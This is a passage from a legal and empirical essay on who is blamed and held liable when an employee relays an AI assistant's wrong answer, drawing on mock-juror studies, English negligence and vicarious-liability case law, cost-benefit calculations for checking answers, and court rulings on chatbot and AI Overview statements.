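The lower figure better shows whether people actively move blame away from the company. The higher one assumes that the company should absorb everything, which is reasonable but which participants had not accepted. Even 26 may be slightly too many, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times. Some participants may simply have changed their minds about the case.

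The users in this experiment are also very different from workers. Besides the editor, they include a fan who makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice and a man who gives his friend an AI-written diet plan. Nobody ordered them to use the AI, set them a time limit or measured their output. An employee who relays a wrong answer under those pressures might get less blame than these users did, and the employer, who does not appear in these stories, might get some of the blame.

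### When following the AI helps the human

Medicine has a clearer standard of care than most office work, and several research teams have used malpractice cases to test mock jurors. A team led by Michael Bernstein presented more than 1,300 people with cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and almost three quarters when the AI had found it.

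The version in which both missed the bleed is the one that resembles a relayed error, and in it the AI did not make things worse for the human. It may have helped slightly, but with at most about 270 people per group, the six-point difference could easily be chance. Support for the patient fell further, to a third, when participants also learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. The same kind of evidence might help the helpline employee, since relying on an assistant that is right 199 times in 200 sounds sensible.

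How the radiologist worked also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by some of the same researchers, in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who saw no bleed on a scan the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 53% did if the radiologist had read it both before and after, which meant missing the bleed twice but showed more effort.

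Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested the point about following the AI on a larger scale in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In their scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. The researchers asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision.

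When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought accepting the advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. American adults rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74, while German doctors rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. The American results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 adults.

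These results do not fit easily with a general tendency to blame the nearest human, but they do not carry over to every relayed error. Choosing a dose takes judgment, and accepting the standard one would look reasonable even without an AI, whereas someone could have looked up whether a policy covers a garden wall. Jurors who sympathise with a doctor for trusting a good system may be less forgiving of a lawyer who never checked whether a case existed.

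### Blaming the machine or its maker

Nguyen and colleagues review several other experiments in which people put more blame on the technology. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. But Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system drove as a team and both erred, people blamed the automated system less. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. This suggests that people may blame a worker and still want the company to pay.

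Whom people blame seems to depend a good deal on who appears in the story. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when researchers added a developer to a chain of events that already included an AI and its human user, ratings of the user went down and ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for running no safety tests as for ignoring test results to make money.

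Avery, by contrast, found that drivers received no less blame when compared with the company than when compared with the AI. But Avery only changed the label at one end of the blame scale. The accident reports described no wrongdoing by the company, and a developer is much easier to blame when it has, for example, skipped its safety tests.

Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) gave different reasons for blame when they answered in their own words. They commonly said the human should have understood the AI's limits, and many asked why the person had not shut it down. Others blamed the programmer as the source of whatever the AI did. Participants with more AI experience often blamed the user's poor prompting, so a manager who knows the tools well may be more likely to blame the worker.

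The experiments support a narrower claim than Elish's. When people can choose only between a human and an AI, they usually blame the human more than they would blame a human with a human partner, typically by about ten points out of a hundred. That tendency is fairly small, and other facts can outweigh it. Telling participants about the difficulty of handovers removed it in Avery's bail case, and a second look at the scan shifted opinion about the radiologist by more than twenty points.

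The mock jurors in the experiment on blame leakage also paid attention to such facts. They had said whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When two parties had both contributed by accident, the one that jurors thought had more duty and ability to prevent the harm got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. This suggests that the helpline employee's share would depend heavily on whether people hear about the six-minute limit.

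### From survey answers to verdicts

These participants read a short account alone at a screen, without the witnesses, opposing lawyers or fellow jurors of a real trial. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, cautions that further research is needed to learn how far such perceptions of radiologists translate into real legal outcomes. Real verdicts can't settle the question directly either, because an AI is never a party and jurors never state how much they would have blamed it.

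A comparison with real juries gives reason for doubt. In the last stage of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about legal rules under which a small change in someone's share of the fault makes a large difference to who pays. Under one of these rules, a victim who is 50% at fault gets no compensation. One participant then lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

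Such convenient changes were rare. Participants crossed one of these thresholds in 10 of 258 records, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group. The researchers use this result to argue for making careless AI companies and users jointly liable. But the paper also cites a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so eliminates the victim's compensation. The states may differ in other ways, but real jurors may respond to the financial consequences more than the online participants did.

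An employer may also have to pay for the share of fault a jury assigns to its employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two and treated the employer as responsible for 64%. Under a rule like this, an insurer would not save any money if a jury shifted blame from the insurer to its helpline employee.

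Surveys may still matter for disputes that never reach a verdict. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court, and Avery argues that lawyers' and insurers' expectations about jurors influence what they offer. German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint, and in England a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. The German doctors in the cancer study answered much like the lay participants, which is some evidence that experts share these intuitions, at least about medicine.

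Survey answers could be a better guide to decisions inside a firm. A manager deciding whether to dismiss the helpline employee may, like the participants, hear a short account of the mistake and act on a first impression. But none of these experiments put managers in that position, and unlike the participants, a manager who set the six-minute limit has a motive to blame the employee.

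## When the worker's reliance on the AI is negligent

If the caller with the garden wall sued the helpline employee, the court would have to decide whether the employee was negligent, which is a narrower question than whether people would blame them. A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care and cause them foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. Lawfare, an American publication, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, and English lawyers use much the same list. The caller would have to show that each element is more likely than not.

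Given the figures in the example, the employee was probably careless. But the customer's claim against the employee would probably still fail, because an employee who speaks for a company usually owes the customer no personal duty of care.

### Whether the worker owes the caller a duty

The caller has lost money, but the wrong answer did not injure them or damage their property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts are much more reluctant to recognise a duty to prevent it than a duty to prevent injuries. As Skrine's *Mind Your Words* recounts, the English Court of Appeal held in 1951 that a careless statement could lead to liability for such a loss only if the two sides had a contract or a fiduciary relationship (one of special trust).

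*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) changed this. An advertising agency asked whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable answer "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. Lawyers call a breach of this duty negligent misstatement. The agency still lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

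Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that a reasonable person who knows that someone is trusting their answer can decline to answer, answer with a clear warning, or simply answer. Someone who simply answers has accepted some responsibility for doing so carefully. A worker who relays an error always takes this last option, because they pass on the answer as correct.

But the employee spoke on the insurer's phone line about the insurer's policy, so the responsibility may be the insurer's alone. *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998) is the leading case on this question. Two people opened a health food shop in Rugby after a franchise company sent them financial projections, based largely on the managing director's shop in Salisbury. The company had prepared the figures carelessly, and the new shop failed after 18 months of losses. By then the franchise company was insolvent, so they sued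 the managing director, Mr Mistlin.

The House of Lords rejected the claim. A director or employee is personally liable for this kind of loss only if they personally assumed responsibility and the claimant could reasonably rely on that. Giliker, in *Piercing the conceptual veil of voluntary assumption of responsibility*, notes that the shop's owners had no personal contact with Mistlin and received letters on the company's notepaper.

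Although the caller talked to the employee, most people would understand "you're covered" as the insurer's answer and would not expect the employee to pay if it was wrong. A court would probably find that the employee had no personal duty unless they said something unusual, such as "I'll personally make sure you get the money".

Professionals face more risk, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Merrett v Babb* (2001) shows. John Babb, an employed surveyor, valued a house at £47,500 for a building society and failed to report properly on cracks. The society gave the buyers his report without his name or his firm's. The firm later closed when its owner went bankrupt, and the owner's trustee cancelled its insurance, leaving old claims uncovered. Diana Merrett, one of the buyers, sued Babb, and the court held him personally liable for damages of £14,500 plus interest, which he had no insurance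 to cover.

The Court of Appeal relied on an earlier case about a council's in-house valuer, in which Lord Griffiths had said that being an employee "can make no difference". The deciding factor was the professional's knowledge that the buyer was relying on his skill. Babb's buyers did not know who he was, so personal contact cannot explain why the courts treated him differently from Mistlin. Estates Gazette called it perverse that courts now seemed more willing to hold an employee personally responsible than a director.

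Later courts have read the decision narrowly. Wright Hassall's *Courts dismiss two Merrett v Babb type professional negligence claims* describes a claim against another employed valuer that a court dismissed in 2014. The court treated *Merrett* as a policy decision to protect people of modest means who were buying cheap homes and would foreseeably not get their own survey.

These cases reflect a disagreement about what "assuming responsibility" means. A passage from *Hedley Byrne* in *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* describes the responsibility as "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". In 2000, Lord Slynn wrote that it is not so much assumed as "recognised or imposed by the law". If responsibility has to be voluntary, it is hard to see why Babb was liable, since he never offered to accept responsibility for his firm's work. If judges impose it, the result depends on whom they think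 the law should protect, and Giliker complains that this gives lower courts little guidance.

An employed surveyor who copies an AI assistant's valuation into a mortgage report on a modest house could therefore face a claim like Merrett's, but a helpline employee who relays an error from the same assistant probably could not.

### Working out whether a check was worth making

The employee's carelessness can matter even if the employee owes no personal duty, for instance if the caller sues the insurer over how its staff handled the call. A court would then ask whether the employee acted as a reasonable person would have.

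The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions prevent only some of the harm, so the test should compare B with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

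On the helpline, a check takes 4 minutes of an employee's time at £18 an hour:

B = 4/60 × £18 = £1.20

The assistant is wrong in 1 of 200 answers, 1 caller in 4 acts on the answer, and the loss is £4,000. An unchecked answer therefore carries an expected loss of:

1/200 × 1/4 × £4,000 = £5

Suppose a check catches only 80% of errors, because the employee may also misread the policy. Each check then costs £1.20 and prevents £4 of expected loss, so skipping it is negligent under Hand's test. Over 200 calls, the insurer would spend £240 on checks and prevent an average of £800 in losses.

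The answer changes as the assistant improves. If p is its error rate, a check prevents an expected loss of p × 1/4 × £4,000 × 0.8, or £800 × p. This equals £1.20 when p is 0.0015, about one error in 667 answers.

| Error rate | Expected loss per unchecked answer | Loss a check prevents | Does a £1.20 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | £20.00 | £16.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | £5.00 | £4.00 | Yes |
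| 1 in 667 | £1.50 | £1.20 | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1.00 | £0.80 | No |

If the assistant makes one error in 1,000 calls, an employee who never opens the policy is acting reasonably by this test, because checking every answer in 4,000 calls would cost £4,800 and prevent only £3,200 of losses. The assistant would still make about four errors in those calls, and on average one caller would act on one of them and lose £4,000. If the model provider was also careful, nobody was negligent, and a caller who can claim only in negligence would bear the whole loss. Better models would make such losses rarer but could make each one harder to recover.

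Individual calls differ widely from these averages. If the caller is about to spend £40,000 on an extension, a check is worthwhile unless errors are rarer than about 1 in 6,667. For a £400 fence, the threshold is 1 in 67. A careful employee would therefore ask what the work will cost before deciding whether to check. The employee can also take quicker precautions than opening the policy. Saying "I think so, but get it in writing before you hire anyone" takes a few seconds, and it can be reasonable to require that even when errors are far too rare to justify a 4-minute check.

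The arithmetic also requires numbers the employee doesn't have. An insurer could estimate the error rate by auditing a sample of answers, but an employee on the phone knows only that the assistant usually seems right. And the test counts a pound of the insurer's staff time as equal to a pound of the caller's savings, although the insurer keeps the money it saves by not checking. One can reasonably object to a firm putting its customers at risk merely because that is cheaper overall.

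English judges consider similar factors but don't normally multiply them. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the street outside a ground. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid thought the difficulty of preventing the accident should not count at all, and that a club that could not play there without substantial risk should not play there. Later courts have been more willing to weigh the burden of precautions, but a judge could easily find a helpline employee careless without a calculation like the one above.

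### Whose care counts when the firm sets the time limit

Hand's test compares a cost to the insurer with a loss to the caller, but under the six-minute limit, an employee who checks the answer risks discipline. Relaying it unchecked may be the employee's only sensible choice, even though the check would be worth £4.

*Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018) suggests how a court might treat this. A man with a head injury went to a London emergency department, where the receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court judged the receptionist against an averagely competent and well-informed person doing that job. It found the hospital trust responsible for the misleading answer, but accepted that pressure on a busy department can matter in deciding whether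 someone was careless.

The helpline employee could likewise argue that any competent colleague with six minutes would have relayed the answer. That seems a good excuse for not opening the policy, but it is a poor one for sounding certain, because admitting that one hasn't checked takes almost no time. If the insurer's script also forbids expressing doubt, the employee has done little that could be called careless.

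The same test can apply to the time limit. The insurer could allow four more minutes per call for £1.20 and prevent £4 of expected loss, so its decision looks unreasonable even if the employee's does not. Whether the insurer has to pay is a question of the employer's liability. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators have responded to opaque AI by requiring human oversight. A person who has no time to look at the AI's answer provides very little oversight.

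*Humans Outside the Loop*, by the law scholar Charlotte Tschider, proposes shifting liability away from the "humans in the loop", mainly towards the organisations that create AI products. The same reasoning could extend to managers who set call limits. But it should not excuse the worker in every case, since a worker with plenty of time and the policy open on another screen can't blame call limits for a failure to check.

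### Causation and damage

A careless worker is liable only if the carelessness caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the mistake. Applying it to the garden wall takes two guesses about what would otherwise have happened.

One question is whether a check would have caught the error. If checks catch 80% of errors, it probably would have. If the policy were so badly written that checks caught only 40%, a check costing £1.20 would still prevent £2 of expected loss, so skipping it would be careless. But the caller could not show from those figures alone that a check would more likely than not have helped. In practice, a court would look at the actual clause on garden walls instead of relying on an average.

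The other is what the caller would have done after hearing "no". Damages for a careless statement are meant to put the caller in the position they would have been in with the right answer, not to pay them as if the policy covered the wall. If the wall was about to fall on the pavement, the caller would have had to repair it anyway and may have lost nothing. If they would have left it alone, their loss is £4,000 minus whatever the repair is worth to them. The calculation above assumed that the whole £4,000 was wasted. If only half was, checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rarer than about one in 333.

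The employee cannot avoid blame by saying that the assistant caused the loss, because a loss can have more than one cause. Here it required both the assistant's false answer and the employee's relaying it to the caller. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a more flexible approach for harder cases, in which several parties' breaches contributed to one harm but none was necessary or sufficient for it. A court can then ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage. Most cases of relayed errors won't need this approach, because the relay was plainly necessary for the loss.

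Callers can also lose part of their damages if they were careless themselves. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is seriously hazardous and that a safer one exists. A caller who had read the exclusion for garden walls and went ahead anyway would be in a similar position. Not reading the policy seems more forgivable. In *Yianni v Edwin Evans* (1982), one of the cases behind *Merrett*, a judge refused to blame house buyers for not commissioning their own survey, because they had relied on the valuer's.

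### Selbst's argument that AI errors escape negligence

The American law scholar Andrew Selbst anticipated the problem of errors without fault before chatbots were common in offices. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considers tools that recommend something to a person who then decides. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is negligent only if more care would have prevented the harm.
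2. Many AI tools look for patterns that people cannot see, so a user often cannot tell a good recommendation from a mistaken one at the time.
3. For those tools, taking more care may not prevent the error.
4. So people harmed by such errors will often have no negligence claim against the user.

A doctor might know that a diagnostic tool is wrong once in 200 cases but not know which case that will be. Over many patients, mistakes become what Selbst calls "statistical certainties embedded within the technology". The tool may reduce the number of injuries but leave the remaining victims without compensation.

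Selbst makes an exception for AI that does things people can do themselves. If a car's vision system mistakes a bus for something else, anyone looking can see the error. The garden wall question is much closer to the bus example than to the diagnosis, because the employee can check the answer against the policy. The argument's second premise is therefore false for many relayed errors, including fabricated citations.

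A separate part of Selbst's article, on the limits of human attention, fits the helpline better. Like a pilot monitoring a reliable autopilot, an employee who has heard a hundred right answers in a row may well fail to notice a wrong one.

Another reply is that the employee doesn't need to foresee the particular mistake. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about developers of AI agents, argues that calling harm unforeseeable because its exact path was novel or obscure "misallocates responsibility". By the same logic, knowing that assistants sometimes misstate policies should be enough to make the mistake foreseeable to a user. This seems right, but it does not fully answer Selbst, who accepts that the argument stretches the usual legal meaning of foreseeability. The doctor can foresee errors in general and still be unable to avoid them without abandoning the tool, which might harm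 more patients.

Courts might also solve the problem gradually by learning what careful use looks like, as they have with earlier technologies. Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly enough, because companies keep their systems secret, the risks depend heavily on context, and AI changes fast. A worker who has learned where last year's model tended to go wrong may know little about this year's. But professional bodies can write guidance faster than courts decide cases, and Mishcon de Reya mentions that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already written some.

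Selbst warns that if the manufacturer simply paid instead, professionals could shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer". The article suggests that legislation should at least require AI to be interpretable and transparent, and that other kinds of regulation may do more for the people harmed.

On the helpline, transparency could mean that the assistant displays the clause it relied on. If reading the clause takes 30 seconds, a check costs 15p instead of £1.20. If the check still catches 80% of errors, it is worthwhile as long as the assistant errs more than about once in 5,300 answers. This would protect callers better, but it would also leave the employee with fewer excuses.

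In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes treating the AI system itself as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose half of all helpline answers come from unaided staff who err once in 50 answers, and half from assistants that err once in 200, with errors equally harmful. The combined rate is one in 80, so the insurer's assistant would not be negligent. This standard would treat assistants that are worse than average as negligent, but it would not compensate a caller who received a good assistant's rare mistake.

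### What the UKJT says about users and professionals

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on AI liability on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was drafted by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It is not binding on any court and covers only unintended harm under English private law.

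The taskforce's statement may still carry weight. Pinsent Masons notes that Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and Legal IT Insider reports that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find this one persuasive, but they may have few chances to apply it soon. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims over a chatbot's negligent misstatement may be impractical to litigate, and a £4,000 claim over a helpline answer is hardly more worth bringing.

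According to Burges Salmon's summary, the taskforce thinks a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Workers are probably less exposed than this suggests. A claimant must still meet the test in *Williams* to recover pure economic loss, so the "user" who pays will often be the firm. A worker whose careless use of AI causes physical injury has much less protection, because courts readily recognise a duty not to injure people.

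For professionals, the taskforce is more specific. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports its view that courts will probably find a professional negligent for not overseeing what an AI system produces. A professional could also be negligent for using an AI system without proper due diligence, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They should make sure that someone has tested it enough for the task, and be able to explain to clients in broad terms how it works. Courts would judge all this by what competent members of the profession do, with the help of expert evidence and professional guidance. (Lawyers have further duties to the court when they cite cases.)

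Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's example, reported by Legal Futures, is a solicitor in a large commercial case who fails to advise the client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing many documents. The taskforce regards AI as a tool like any other, so negligence depends on whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used it.

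This fits Hand's reasoning. If an unaided professional misses something in 1 of 50 documents, while an assistant with a human check misses something in 1 of 1,000, refusing the assistant means 20 times as many errors. But a standard based on what competent colleagues do can also loosen. If assistants improve and most surveyors stop checking them, a surveyor who doesn't check could cite normal practice as a defence. English courts do not have to accept that defence, because the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a judge can reject even a common professional practice if it has no logical basis.

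## When the employer answers for the error

The caller with the garden wall would probably claim against the insurer rather than its helpline employee, because the insurer has more money and the caller thought the answer came from the insurer. The claim could rest on vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for a wrong its employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It could also rest on direct liability, which makes a firm pay for its own statement or carelessness. Direct liability matters especially for relayed errors, because an AI assistant can produce a false answer without any employee being careless.

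### The conditions for vicarious liability

Under English law, an employer is vicariously liable for a legal wrong, such as negligence, if the person who committed it was an employee or in a similar role and the wrong was closely connected with the job. The UK Supreme Court restated the tests for both conditions in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023).

A helpline employee clearly meets the first condition. In less clear cases, judges consider factors such as pay, the organisation's control over the work and how integral the work is to the organisation. They exclude people who are genuinely in business for themselves. Barclays Bank, for example, was not vicariously liable for a doctor accused of assaulting job applicants during medical examinations, because he charged a fee per report and the bank's work was a small part of his practice. Marco Buscaglia,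 the freelancer who compiled the invented book list, might well also count as in business for himself. If so, the companies that sold and printed the list would answer only for their own conduct.

To test the connection, the court asks whether the wrong was so close to what the employee was authorised to do that it can "fairly and properly" count as part of the job. An opportunity created by the job is not enough. In the 2023 case, an elder of the congregation raped a friend at his home. She would not have been there without his role as an elder, but he was not doing an elder's work, and the organisation was not liable. Relayed errors usually pass this test easily because the insurer employs the worker to answer callers.

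Lawyers have traditionally justified vicarious liability by the employer's control over the employee, the risks its business creates, and its ability to pay or insure. The Supreme Court now puts most weight on risk, reasoning that an employer who benefits from an activity should bear the cost of wrongs committed in the course of it. The court treats control as less important than before, and said in the 2023 case that "deeper pockets" do not justify extending liability.

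This reasoning fits the helpline well. The assistant saves time on each call and the insurer keeps the saving, so it seems fair for the insurer to pay when workers carelessly relay the assistant's mistakes. The insurer's control over the work is also a better reason to hold it responsible here than in many modern jobs, since it set the six-minute limit.

### When the employee uses a forbidden tool

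Suppose the insurer bans outside AI tools, but the employee gets the false answer about garden walls from a chatbot on a personal phone. The insurer might argue that the employee was acting outside the job. English courts rejected a similar argument in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), in which a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although the company had told its drivers not to. The company was liable because he was driving its bus as part of its business. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a milkman let a 13-year-old boy help on his round, which the dairy had forbidden, and the dairy was liable when the milkman's careless driving injured the boy.

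The outcome is different if the employee is working against the firm. An internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about disciplinary proceedings, published his colleagues' payroll data to harm the company. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta instead of furthering its business. The employee with the phone is trying, however unwisely, to help the insurer's customer, so the ban would probably not protect the insurer. The insurer would not need a ban to avoid liability if the employee had used the chatbot to advise a neighbour at a barbecue, because that was never part of the job.

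A ban that nobody enforces can even count against the firm. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), decided by the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, a small trade union had given an employee, Tina Johnson, a car for work. Her husband, who was drunk and had no valid licence, took the keys during a family gathering and hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, who now needs round-the-clock care. The union's officers testified that they had repeatedly told staff that only the employee could drive the car. But the union had no written handbook at the time and no signed record that Johnson had received the rule, and its manager said the union wouldn't know if somebody else was driving.

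The jury found the union negligent and assigned it more than twice Johnson's share of the fault. A firm that announces an AI ban once and never asks what its staff use is in a similar position, especially if most of its staff don't know whether a policy exists, as in the Australian survey.

### The gap when no employee did wrong

Vicarious liability extends an employee's liability to the employer, so it doesn't arise if the employee isn't liable. According to Burges Salmon, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's failures because the system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the system carelessly. HSF Kramer notes that a Law Commission discussion paper raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems, but the taskforce's statement describes current law.

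If the employee was careful, or if the assistant errs so rarely that relaying its answer unchecked was reasonable, the employee did nothing wrong that the caller could attribute to the insurer.

The garden wall claim is also difficult because, even if the employee was careless, they probably owed the caller no personal duty, as the previous section explained. Without that duty, there is no negligence for which the insurer could be liable. The caller would do better to argue that the insurer itself took responsibility for the answer and that its staff's carelessness counts as its own.

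The reason judges give for vicarious liability applies whether or not a person made the error. The insurer benefits from the assistant's work as it does from the employee's. If it replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot that made the same mistakes, it would take on the same risk for the same profit but would no longer be vicariously liable for those mistakes, so direct liability would have to cover them.

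### The firm's own carelessness

A firm can be directly liable for how it chose the tool and organised the work around it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that a court will often need to examine which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select the model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

For the helpline, such an argument might start with the cost of an audit. Having staff check a sample of 1,000 answers against the policies, at £1.20 each, would cost the insurer £1,200. Callers would expect to lose the same amount from just 240 unchecked answers at an error rate of one in 200. An insurer that takes thousands of calls a month would struggle to justify never having done an audit. If it did one, found about five errors and kept the six-minute limit anyway, its decision would be even harder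 to defend.

American law has a similar rule. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania quotes a widely used summary of agency law, under which an employer is liable for its own negligence in giving orders, making rules, choosing people or tools for risky work, and supervising that work. This covers most of what can go wrong when a firm introduces an AI assistant. Under this rule, an employee who says "I only had six minutes" in their own defence also gives the victim evidence against the insurer.

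The firm holds most of the evidence for such a claim, and a caller may not know that a limit existed. Courts can partly correct for this. When a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, English judges may treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the taskforce's examples of a developer who should have recorded a system's inputs and a professional who should have written down why they trusted an output. By the same reasoning, a firm that should have logged its assistant's answers might not benefit from failing to do so.

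### Duties a firm cannot hand over

A firm keeps a few duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, even when someone else does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson taught by outside contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent, even if it had chosen them carefully.

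The taskforce applied this idea to AI in its final statement. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a company. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute.

The law is less clear when nobody was careless. Mishcon de Reya reports that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But the duty in *Woodland* was to ensure that someone took reasonable care, and the council's liability depended on the contractor's negligence. If the trust, the developer and the doctor all took reasonable care and the tool still missed a tumour, a court would have to decide whether software can fail to take care. The safer reading is that these duties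 stop a firm from avoiding liability by blaming somebody else, but don't always make it liable for an error that was nobody's fault.

Such duties would not help the caller much in any case, because they are rare and the usual examples involve people who depend on an institution for their safety, such as patients, prisoners and schoolchildren. An insurer's helpline does not look after its callers in that sense.

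### One false sentence from three speakers

Suppose the false sentence is always "Your policy covers garden walls", and only the speaker changes.

If a chatbot on the insurer's website gives the answer directly, the obvious comparison is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that it made "no difference" whether a statement came from a static page or a chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

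The tribunal did not identify anyone at Air Canada who had been careless, and the airline gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal seems to have found carelessness mainly because the chatbot's answer was wrong and the airline did not explain why. A higher court might want evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot. In a 2024 message to fellow scholars, the legal academic Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling illustrates well why a chatbot's words count as the firm's own, but it is weak authority on how much care the firm must take.

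Air Canada would probably have owed just as much if an employee had read the chatbot's false answer to Moffatt. Moffatt would still have relied on the airline's word, and could also have tried to show that the employee was careless. Moffatt did phone Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and says an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 for each flight, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for the fare after travelling.

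A warning is more likely to get lost when an employee relays the AI's answer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise firms to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI, that it may be wrong and that its answers do not represent the firm's views. A caller to an insurer never sees a label on the employee's screen, so the insurer cannot expect that label to protect it from liability as the disclaimer protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*.

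An employee who rewrites the assistant's sentence, say in an email under the insurer's letterhead, has put more of their own judgment into it. This hardly changes the insurer's liability for its own statement, but the employee can less easily claim to have only passed on a message. Someone who had time to write an email probably also had time to check the policy. If the assistant wrote "probably covered, check the schedule" and the employee shortened this to "covered", the error is at least partly the employee's, and ordinary vicarious liability fits much better.

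Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that a party is more likely to count as the publisher of a defamatory statement if it manually reviews the AI's output first. Most businesses would still be mistaken to skip review, since deliberately using AI to publish statements in the course of business also points towards liability. Burges Salmon adds that several common defences will be unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed.

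### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court went further than the Canadian tribunal in treating AI output as a company's own speech. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which are generated summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

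LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May that the AI overview was Google's own statement and not a display of other people's content. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that someone who makes a statement is not normally excused because others could disprove it by further research. The overview was understandable on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. An insurer that tells staff to verify every answer, but counts on the assistant to shorten calls, has the same problem.

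The court also worried that the publisher might have no remedy against anybody if Google were responsible only for obvious violations that someone had reported. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims.

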